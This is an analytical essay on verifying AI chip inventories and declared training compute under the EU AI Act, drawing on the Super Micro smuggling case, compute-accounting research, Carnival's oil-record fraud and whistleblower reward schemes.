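An unannounced visit would have left little time to prepare the dummy servers with a hair dryer. The inspector should also choose which servers to test at random from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. Otherwise the customer could keep ten real servers near the door and offer those.

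An inspector needs to test only a few servers if most of the stock is fake. Suppose a warehouse should contain 5,000 servers. If all of them are replicas, testing one is enough. If 500 are replicas, 30 random tests have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. With only 50 replicas, the chance falls to about 26%, and the inspector would need around 300 tests to raise it to 95%. A small sample could therefore be enough for a regulator worried about large-scale diversion, but not for one who wanted to account for every chip.

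If an inspector tries to switch the servers on, a replica that doesn't work will fail immediately. An ordinary warehouse may not have the right power supply, however, because a server with eight of these chips can use around 10 kilowatts at full load. The inspector could seal the sampled servers and watch them being moved to a data centre for the test. Starting up isn't enough on its own, since somebody could fit a real server with older, cheaper chips.

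Cryptographic identification deals with the older-chip problem. The maker puts a secret key in each chip during manufacture and keeps a matching certificate. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Unlike a sticker, which can be moved to another box, the key can be copied only by extracting it from inside the chip, which is meant to be extremely difficult.

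Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, the models named in the indictment, already have such keys, mainly so that customers can confirm that a rented chip is genuine. The August audit could have used them without any new technology. However, a replica with a network connection could pass the inspector's number to a real chip in China and return that chip's response, so the inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before sending the number.

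Inspectors can also use the speed of light to calculate a chip's maximum distance from a known place, a method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted computer at that place sends the chip a number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip might be far away or the network might be slow.

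Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software that could show roughly where its chips were operating, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably would not. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers to China* that some American lawmakers pushed for a law requiring location tracking in advanced chips after the indictment, while industry leaders doubted that it would fully stop the trade. Such a law would also do nothing about chips sold before it took effect unless the maker could add tracking through a software update.

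If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips. Running them all at full load would take more than 60 megawatts, roughly what 50,000 American homes use on average. A Super Micro auditor who doubted Company-1's leases could have asked the data centre's owner or the local power company whether it was supplying anything close to that. Low power use wouldn't have settled the matter alone, since Company-1 could say that the servers were still in their boxes, but Company-1 would then have needed to explain why it had left billions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing chips unused for months.

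At the failure rate Erben and colleagues give for large clusters, 50,000 working chips would have a hardware fault about once an hour. Most faults don't require a new part, but a customer that size would normally ask the manufacturer for some replacements and technical help. Jacobs notes Nvidia's argument that diverted servers receive no official support or software updates. A large customer that rarely asks for support should therefore attract attention, although it may use another repair company.

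### Chips missing from a developer's list

A developer's compute total depends on how many chips it used and for how long, so a regulator cannot check the total without knowing how many chips there are and where. (Turning chip-hours into FLOP takes further assumptions about the chips' speed and how busy they were.)

The replica servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to conceal that chips were missing. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would probably hide chips it was using instead, and the easiest way would be to leave them off the list. Suppose it lists 20,000 chips that trained a model for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, and omits another 5,000 that ran in a different building for the same period. The true total is 36 million, but an inspector could switch on every listed server and check every key without finding anything wrong.

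Auditors normally look for a sample of listed items on the shelves, which reveals missing stock, and check a sample of items on the shelves against the list, which reveals unlisted stock. The second test works only in buildings the auditor knows about. To find other buildings, a regulator would need records from chip sellers, cloud companies and power suppliers.

Sellers' records can be wrong too. Super Micro's paperwork allegedly named Company-1 as the user of servers that had gone to China, so a regulator relying on it would have looked for them in the wrong country. A useful chip register would need an update after every resale or rental, and occasional checks that the chip at the recorded address could still sign with its own key.

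Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier AI appear to require developers to list their chips by serial number and location. Such a list would be sensitive because thieves and saboteurs could use it to find the chips. A regulator could start by asking developers to attach to each compute declaration only a confidential list of the sites used and the number of chips at each. It could then ask the companies that sold or rented out the chips to confirm those numbers directly.

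## Checking declared training compute under the EU AI Act

A confirmed list of a developer's chips shows how much computing power the developer has, but not how much went into a particular model. The EU AI Act relies on the figure for each model. Above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer must generally test its model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer whose model is slightly above the threshold could avoid these duties by declaring slightly less compute. Honest estimates of the same training run can differ by more than the amount that developer would need to hide.

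Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training compute costs roughly $7 million, which many companies could afford. The leading developers have less to gain from a false figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so Meta would have had to hide almost three-quarters of that compute to get below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

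### What the developer has to send

Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer's notification to the Commission state the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation (the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves) and the model's basic architecture.

They think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will cross the threshold, because developers plan before committing that much computing power. They suggest that the developer notify the regulator when it allocates the chips, send more detail when training ends, and update the figures when the model is final.

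An early notification would also make falsification harder. Anyone who later understated the total would have to explain why the run used less compute than planned. Plans change for legitimate reasons, but the regulator could ask what the spare chips were used for instead.

A developer that claims to be below the threshold sends no notification, so a check on a suspiciously low figure would probably start with the developer's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

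### Two estimates of the same run

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a developer uses 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days and assumes 40% utilisation. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model:

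compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6. If the same developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

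This simple formula is usually accurate enough. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the developer should count only the parameters in use.

The estimates in the example differ by a factor of about 1.65. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this gap alone is not suspicious. Most of the uncertainty probably comes from utilisation, which Erben and colleagues say is typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

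| Assumed utilisation | Hardware-based estimate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 24% | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.56 × 10^25 |

The developer's chips may have achieved only 24% utilisation, in which case the two estimates almost agree and the model is below the threshold. But if they did achieve 40%, about 2.8 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours went into work missing from the token count. A regulator should therefore ask for the utilisation that the developer's software measured during the run, not a figure that somebody chose afterwards.

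Quoting the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. Chips work roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but quoted the 16-bit speed would halve its hardware-based estimate.

Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which here is about 7.8 × 10^24. This mean is closer to the smaller estimate, so a developer could lower it substantially by understating only one of the two. It seems safer to investigate whenever either estimate is above the threshold.

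### Checks in the Joint Research Centre study

The easiest check is to require both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but a developer that needs to hide only a few per cent could do so and stay well within that limit. The comparison also would not catch deliberate fraud, since someone could falsify the inputs to both formulas to make the estimates agree.

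**Energy.** The regulator could work out the total chip-hours from the electricity the chips used. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, 5,000 chips running for 60 days use about 9 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared 3,000 chips would have to explain about 3.6 gigawatt-hours of extra use. This works only if the figure comes from a meter or the power company. The Act lets developers estimate their energy use, and an estimate calculated from false chip-hours would repeat the falsehood. A data centre's electricity bill also covers cooling and any other work in the building.

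A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network for two months was probably training a large model. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time, peak speed and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the customer may have used some of the time for other things. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for this data as proof of compliance. That would avoid much of the legal difficulty of demanding records from outside Europe, but developers that were hiding compute would presumably not ask for the data.

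This check is weaker when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, so the regulator would have to rely more on chip sellers and power companies.

**Lists of large clusters.** A regulator could keep a list of large chip clusters and their owners, and ask any owner that has declared no large model what it uses its chips for. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. An American executive order, in force from 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A list with that limit would miss the 5,000 chips in the example, which can reach the EU threshold in two months.

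Models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks, so the regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its scores. The developer would only need to provide access to the model. But training methods improve quickly. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a developer a year ahead of its rivals in efficiency would look as if it had hidden two-thirds of its compute. An unusually good score is a reason to check the developer's records, but it would not prove much on its own.

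### Work with the wrong label

The estimates also depend on which work counts as training the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count nearly everything they spend on developing a model, including failed versions, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model it learns from. It gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of the more powerful model that V3 had learned from.

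Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower rule. They would count compute that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training signals tailored to the model as it learns. They would normally exclude compute used for failed experiments, discarded versions and reusable synthetic training data. They acknowledge that the last exclusion is a problem because the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total.

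The choice between the broad and narrow rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the final training run and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data for it. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 under the broad rule, which is above the threshold, but only 9 × 10^24 under the narrow rule, which excludes the data generation. A developer that used the narrow rule would not have falsified anything, but it would have a strong reason to describe as much work as possible as "data generation".

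There is a similar dispute over whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, so that they have no reason to do less of this work. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because it is often hard to separate safety training from training that makes a model more capable. Their argument seems stronger where falsification is a concern, because every exemption requires someone to judge what a job was really for.

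Whichever rule applies, the most useful proposal from Casper and colleagues is an itemised report that an auditor can check. It would list what the developer counted, what it left out and why, and explain each estimate. A single total would not show the regulator that anything had been left out, but with an itemised report it could add the excluded items back in and see how close the new total comes to the threshold.

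### Accounting for every chip-hour

An itemised report can still omit a run. Compute accounting can expose the omission because it starts from the chips instead of the declared models and requires an explanation for every available chip-hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a check might work between rival states, but the basic method also suits a regulator and a company.

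Suppose the AI Office asks the developer in the example what its 5,000 chips did for those 60 days.

| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 4,400,000 | Training logs and measured speed |
| Smaller experiments | 900,000 | Job records |
| Answering customers' requests | 1,000,000 | Customer billing |
| Repairs and idle time | 500,000 | Fault records and low power readings |
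| Unexplained | 400,000 | None |
| Available | 7,200,000 | The cloud company's bill |

If the evidence is accurate, the hardware-based estimate was too high because it assumed all the chips trained one model for the whole period. The smaller experiments come to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even if they all count, the total is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The unexplained 400,000 chip-hours are enough for nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a hidden project would need almost three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The regulator can reasonably tolerate a remainder of this size once, but not indefinitely.

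A dishonest developer would try to leave no chip-hours unexplained. It could label a hidden run "repairs", which the power readings should contradict, or exaggerate the declared model's training time. If it claimed 30% utilisation, the declared model would appear to need about 5.8 million chip-hours instead of 4.4 million, which would account for the unexplained time and cover about another million chip-hours of hidden work. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so a claim of 30% is hard to dismiss without investigation.

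They propose three ways to deal with this.

- The checker assumes that the developer trained its model efficiently, and allows only the chip-hours that an efficient run would need. An honest developer with slow code would then fail the check, so the checker might have to help it speed up.
- The checker estimates the number of operations from measurements such as power use. This is difficult because a chip's efficiency depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data it moves, its clock speed and even the weather. Meta found that its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.
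- The checker compares the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Someone might be able to imitate the expected pattern while doing other work, and nobody seems to know yet how hard that would be.

Rerunning a short stretch of the declared training on similar chips would also show how fast the code runs, which would make that speed harder to exaggerate.

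None of this would reveal a run on a cluster that the regulator does not know about.

### Measuring the chips directly

A developer can alter its job records, so Baker and colleagues also consider having the chips keep their own records. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. This software could log what the chip does and sign the log with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. Confidential Computing could let a regulator test a developer's models and data without seeing them, and assure the regulator that nobody has tampered with the test.

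Versions of both features already exist, but they are not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. Power sensors can be added to existing servers, and network taps can record samples of the data passing between chips. The regulator and the developer could both inspect these devices before installation. But taps that capture all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them, while simpler taps would record only part of it. Baker and colleagues think external devices suit cases where a small undeclared fraction of compute is not a major concern.

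Their paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed, and they stress that many of these technologies still have to be built or tested. The AI Office could start without them by checking cloud bills, power bills and job logs. These checks would probably catch a careless falsifier and force a careful one to recruit more helpers.

### Runs split into smaller pieces

A developer could also divide a large training run so that no cloud company sees enough of it to be suspicious. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to breaking a large bank deposit into amounts too small for the bank to report. Splitting a run can hide evidence of its size, but it does not change the developer's duties under the AI Act, which counts cumulative training compute.

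The developer might run the pieces of the training one after another, moving the half-trained model between accounts or cloud companies. It might run them at the same time in several places, with updates exchanged between them. Or it might disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies measure each job's total operations, its speed and the capacity of the network between its servers. A job that exceeds the limits on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The system then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. A combined total or speed above the limit triggers an inspection of the customer.

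The limit for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, or a developer could split a large run into pieces that escape notice. The paper's suggested limit is 10^24 operations for a threshold of 10^26, and the equivalent for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be 10^23. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud companies. Each piece is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the legal threshold but 30 times the limit for a single job. All four companies would therefore record their pieces, and adding the records together would show the true total.

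Somebody would need the authority to check declared training compute against cloud companies' records. This method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share records with each other or a central body. The companies already collect most of the data, but the sharing is only partly in place. The regulator would also need to know who owns each customer, since four subsidiaries of one developer could otherwise look like four unrelated companies. Developers that train in their own data centres would need a separate arrangement.

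Seferis and Fist defend the method by reasoning about different ways to split a run, but do not test it on records of real training. Their best argument is that a developer can add fake activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. They accept false alarms because, they argue, few companies can afford frontier training and inspecting them costs little compared with the harm of missing a dangerous run. But a large customer with dozens of unrelated projects could trigger the alarm constantly, and inspectors might start to treat it as routine, as the control staff at Société Générale did with their alerts.

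The method fails if the pieces can train almost independently, because little data traffic would connect them. Seferis and Fist considered such training unproven for frontier models. The experiments they cited cut communication by a factor of about 500, but used only four servers with eight chips each.

A more recent paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), makes this weakness look more serious. It simulates training across many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, and suggests that such a network could pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing the same work in one place. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about $3.8 billion. The resulting models would be worse than models trained efficiently with the same compute. In one scenario, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model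 about as good as one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

These figures are long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

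Seferis and Fist disagree with Rahman about how easily a regulator could see the data traffic. Seferis and Fist expect regular exchanges of data to leave a recognisable pattern in cloud companies' records. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would help very little, since most of it is encrypted and the sites could vary its timing. Both may be right, because a cloud company knows which customer is sending the data, while an internet provider sees only one busy connection among millions.

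Rahman is more hopeful about chip registers, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and financial records. A scattered network needs more hardware, buildings and staff than a single cluster, so more sellers and employees know something about it. The paper also recommends that registers cover clusters with a lot of memory as well as clusters with fast chips, because memory limits the size of the model that each site can train. It estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about 50%.

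A dishonest company near the EU threshold would have little reason to split its training across sites today, because it could train in one place and understate the compute it used. Splitting would become more attractive if regulators started routinely checking cloud records and cluster sizes.

### Small losses at a Russian nuclear plant

Every method described so far leaves some discrepancy that the checker has to tolerate. In 1992 a worker at Luch, a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By most accounts, he took it over several months in amounts small enough to fit within the processing losses that the plant accepted as normal. The plant's records therefore showed nothing unusual, and the police reportedly caught him by chance.

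Someone who knows the tolerance can do the same with chip-hours. Suppose a developer hides 3% of its chip-hours each month, and the regulator's measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, which is roughly the size of a typical error. In one month, the missing 3% is only 0.6 standard deviations, well within normal variation.

Over twelve months, the hidden amounts add up to 36% of a month's chip-hours. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the random errors partly cancel out. Their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of months, to 5% × √12, or about 17%. The hidden total is now about 2.1 standard deviations.

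The table also gives the chance of catching the developer if the regulator sets its alarm so that an honest company would trigger it 5% of the time. The last column assumes the meter may also have a constant error, or bias, with a standard deviation of 3%.

| Period | Hidden total, as a share of one month | Size in standard deviations | Chance of detection | Size if the meter may be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
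| 1 month | 3% | 0.6 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 36% | 2.1 | 67% | 0.9 |
| 24 months | 72% | 2.9 | 90% | 0.95 |

Checking each month separately is a poor substitute. Twelve monthly tests would falsely flag about 46% of honest developers at least once a year. A regulator could raise the alarm threshold to avoid this, but would then miss more dishonest developers.

Averaging does not remove a constant bias. If a power meter reads 3% too low every month, its error after a year is also 36% of a month's use, exactly enough to conceal the hidden work. If it reads 3% too high, an honest developer appears to be hiding work. When the regulator does not know the direction or exact size of the bias, waiting longer barely helps. The result in the table's last column would never exceed one standard deviation.

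The regulator could measure the bias and correct for it, either by having the developer run a job of known size and comparing the meter's reading with that size, or by installing a meter of a different make alongside the first. Reducing the uncertainty about the bias from 3% to 1% would raise the twelve-month result from 0.9 to 1.7 standard deviations. The developer should not choose the meter or the assumed utilisation, since either choice could bias the result in its favour.

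This cumulative test needs monthly accounts for the whole company. It is much less useful for checking a declaration about a single model, because large training runs usually last only two to four months.

### The permitted error in a declaration

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might allow a margin of error because both estimates of training compute are approximations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines appear to set the margin at 30% of the developer's reported figure.

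The 30% margin is generous near the threshold. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and still be within the margin. It presumably exists for developers that don't know their exact total, and should not excuse one that knows it is above the threshold and reports a lower number. To distinguish the two, the regulator would need the developer's internal estimates, with their dates and inputs. If engineers calculated 1.2 × 10^25 in March and the company declared 9.3 × 10^24 in April, the company should be able to explain what changed.

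With a 30% margin, any model declared at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be above the threshold. The AI Office could ask for cloud or power records in all such cases, but not for most smaller models.

The regulator could also compare each developer's declarations over several years with its own estimates. Honest errors should fall above and below those estimates about equally often. If a developer's figure were lower than the regulator's for eight models in a row, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 256, even if every declaration were within the margin. The regulator's method might overestimate compute, so before drawing a conclusion the regulator should check whether other developers' figures fall short by the same amount.

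## False oil records on ships and the crew members who reported them

Large ships must keep an oil record book, a log of what the crew does with oily waste. The ship's engineers write it at sea, where no inspector can watch them. Since the 1990s the United States has prosecuted shipping companies whose crews dumped the waste and falsified the book, and most of the known cases seem to have depended on a crew member who told the authorities. Under American law, that crew member can receive up to half the fine. Someone who reports a false training log at an AI developer has some legal protection but usually cannot expect a reward.

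### How inspectors test the book

Water and oil leak into the bottom of a ship's engine room and collect there as bilge water. The crew can pay to unload it in port or pass it through an oily water separator, where a monitor stops the discharge if the water is still too oily. Hammond's *Oil Record Book Violation Cases* explains that the officer in charge must sign each entry in the oil record book and the ship's master must sign each completed page.

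The United States generally cannot enforce these record-keeping rules against a foreign ship for false entries its crew made on the high seas. It can act when the ship enters an American port and the crew presents the false record book as true. Likewise, if a company trains its model abroad, a regulator may have no power over the data centre but can punish the company for answering its questions falsely.

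Inspectors begin with the ship's pollution-prevention certificate and oil record book, according to RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*. A checklist from Deutsche Flagge, the German flag administration, also includes checking that the tank capacities in the two documents agree. Comparing the book with the ship itself reveals more. The figures below are invented.

| Check | Entry in the book | What the inspector finds |
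|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 12 cubic metres of bilge water on board | The tank holds 5 |
| Separator capacity | 20 cubic metres treated in two hours | The machine can treat 5 an hour, so 10 at most |
| Expected waste | 2 tonnes of sludge from 1,200 tonnes of heavy fuel | At a typical 1%, the fuel should have left about 12 |
| Equipment | Separator in regular use | The crew cannot make it work, or a pipe has fresh marks where somebody unbolted it |

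These checks are similar to comparing chip-hours with power bills, and they have the same weakness. The amount of waste varies with the fuel and the state of the engine, so a careful engineer can keep false entries plausible.

### The Caribbean Princess

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess discovered that colleagues were using a "magic pipe" to bypass the separator and dump oily waste into the sea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* reports that one discharge was about 4,227 gallons, 23 miles off the English coast. At the same time, the engineers ran clean seawater through the ship's equipment to create a digital record that would account for the missing waste.

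The machine had recorded real water passing through it, so the record was misleading even though nobody had altered it.

The engineer's supervisors pushed back when he raised the matter, according to Seitz (2022), the federal judge who later supervised the company's probation. He took photographs, resigned when the ship reached Southampton, and went to the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Senior engineers then removed the pipe and ordered the crew to lie. The chief engineer ran a sham meeting about the allegations and held up a sign that read "LA is listening", because a device in the control room recorded conversations that head office in Los Angeles might hear.

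Photographs showed the pipe in place before the removal and missing afterwards. Like the informant's copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, the photographs preserved evidence that the people under investigation could no longer destroy. Some of the crew lied again when the US Coast Guard examined the ship in New York that September.

Illegal discharges from the Caribbean Princess began in 2005. Its owner, Carnival, was then still under a court-ordered compliance plan from an earlier conviction for falsifying records on six ships, according to Solow's *First Annual Report of the Court Appointed Monitor (2017-2018)* (2018). Neither the plan nor eight years of port calls stopped the discharges. Investigators also found illegal practices on four other ships belonging to Princess, the Carnival subsidiary that ran the Caribbean Princess.

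Princess agreed in December 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million. In April 2017, the court also imposed five years' probation and awarded $1 million to the engineer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*.

### Preparing ships for the auditor

During the probation, an outside auditor inspected Carnival's ships, and Steven Solow, a monitor whom the company had nominated and paid, reported to the court. From about June 2017, Carnival sent its own teams to ships roughly a week before scheduled audits to find and fix problems. It did not tell Solow or the auditor, and Solow knew of no reports that the teams had left behind.

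On 4 December 2017 the company promised Judge Seitz that it would stop. According to the *Government's Final Status Report* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), a second undisclosed programme of ship visits began about five days later and continued until March 2018. The manager in charge of the court's compliance plan did not know about it.

In June 2019 Carnival admitted six violations of probation and had to pay another $20 million. Court documents showed that one purpose of the visits was to avoid adverse findings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. The other violations included false training records on two ships and a discharge of plastic that the crew had not recorded accurately. Carnival had also tried to change the definition of a "major non-conformity" to exclude problems the company had found first and fixed.

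Secretly fixing faults just before an audit misleads an auditor who uses the inspected ships to judge the rest, even though the repairs are good for the ships and many companies review themselves before an inspector arrives. Carnival had 75 ships under the plan, and the auditor initially made about 31 ship audits a year. Suppose 40% of the ships had a serious fault, and the teams repaired three-quarters of those faults on ships about to be audited. The auditor would find faults on 10% of the inspected ships and think the fleet was in good order, while about 40% of the other ships still had a serious fault.

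Staff at an AI developer who knew which month an auditor would sample could do much the same by tidying the descriptions of that month's compute jobs. The auditor should therefore choose the month only after someone outside the project has copied all the logs, and the company should have to disclose any review it did to prepare for the audit.

Carnival argued that security rules made unannounced audits impossible. Such rules do make these audits difficult, both on ships and in data centres. Clearing named auditors in advance would remove most of the difficulty, and an auditor with permanent access to the job logs could check them remotely without telling anyone.

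Seitz thought the fines had limited effect on a company with revenue above $15 billion a year. She wrote that she got the leaders personally involved only after threatening to close American ports to Carnival's ships. Even then, Princess pleaded guilty to another violation in January 2022 because it had not set up an independent internal investigation office. Managers had delayed and influenced draft reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. At least once, the company invited an executive to comment on a draft report about allegations against that executive.

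### Do rewards work?

The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a judge give up to half the fine to a person whose information leads to a conviction. The Princess engineer's $1 million was a small share of the $40 million penalty because most of the penalty was a fine for conspiracy or money for community projects. Seitz's breakdown lists fines of $500,000 on each of the four counts under the Act, so the engineer received half of that $2 million.

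Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reviewed 100 prosecutions under the Act from 1993 to 2017. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) reports that courts awarded 206 people more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000, which is several years' pay for many sailors. In a 2007 case against Overseas Shipholding Group, a dozen crew members each received $437,500, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One of them had kept a journal hidden inside another book.

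The firm has an interest in rewards, and its sample contains only successful cases. The 76% could mean that inspectors rarely notice a false record book on their own, or that prosecutors rarely win without a witness. The figure also does not show how many of these people would have stayed silent without the money. The Princess engineer resigned and went to a British agency, so an American reward seems unlikely to have been his main motive.

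*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, provides better evidence from 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in industries where such claims are uncommon. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but money very probably explains some of so large a gap.

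The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* covered 1,921 fraud cases collected from the association's members. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and just over half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit exposed the next largest share, 14%, and external audit exposed 3%.

Both sets of figures leave out undiscovered frauds. In a later paper, Dyck and the same two co-authors estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If some kinds of fraud leave no unhappy colleague to report them, tips will look more effective than they are. The association's members also choose which cases to submit, and Dyck's earlier study covered only large listed companies. The 3% figure may understate the value of external audits, because any frauds that audits deter never enter the data.

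### What AI staff can rely on in late 2026

EU law protects far more people than California's SB 53. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report breaches through the AI Office's confidential channel. But many of the engineers who train frontier models work in the United States, where an EU rule against dismissal probably wouldn't help them much.

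Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the country who report AI security weaknesses or violations, and would stop companies from using employment agreements to make workers waive those rights.

| Law or programme | Whom it protects or pays | Reward |
|---|---|---|
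| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | None |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Office channel | Most people who learn of a breach through work | None at EU level |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | None, though a worker who suffered retaliation could claim double back pay |
| SEC programme | People who report breaches of securities law | 10–30% of penalties above $1 million |

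A report of a false compute figure would qualify for the SEC's whistleblower programme only if the false figure also broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors. That is possible for a developer raising billions of dollars, but investors may not care whether a model took more or less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Copying the shipping rule into state law would give a senior AI researcher little incentive to report. The reward would be at most $500,000, half of California's maximum fine. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement, risked about $2 million in shares, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. A $500,000 reward might matter more to a data-centre technician or contractor, who may also have a better view of the chips.

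Most employees will probably report to their own company first. In AIWI's six cases with named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, every whistleblower reported internally first and later went outside the company. AIWI selected these cases from more than 70, so they do not show how often an internal report succeeds without becoming public.

In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, to have published its internal whistleblowing policy. It did so after public criticism of its exit agreements. Others may have published theirs since, but outsiders need more than a policy to judge how a company handles reports. To judge Carnival's hotline, for example, they would have needed to know who edited the investigators' drafts.

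AIWI also reports that OpenAI used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents to work out who could have leaked information to the press. AIWI did not check its accounts with the companies. If the report is accurate, a company may be able to identify an employee who raises a concern on its systems.

### False reports, delay and secrets

Shipping companies complain that rewards encourage crew members to delay reporting. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) describes crew members who collected evidence for months while the pollution continued, and handed it over only when the ship reached an American port. In a Texas case, a man gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs days after signing a declaration that he knew of no violations. The court awarded him $200,000 instead of the $500,000 that prosecutors wanted.

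In another case, the operator objected that the informant had stayed silent for eight months, through four visits by company superintendents and two outside inspections. He could have spoken sooner, but if the pollution was going on throughout, those six checks had not revealed it either.

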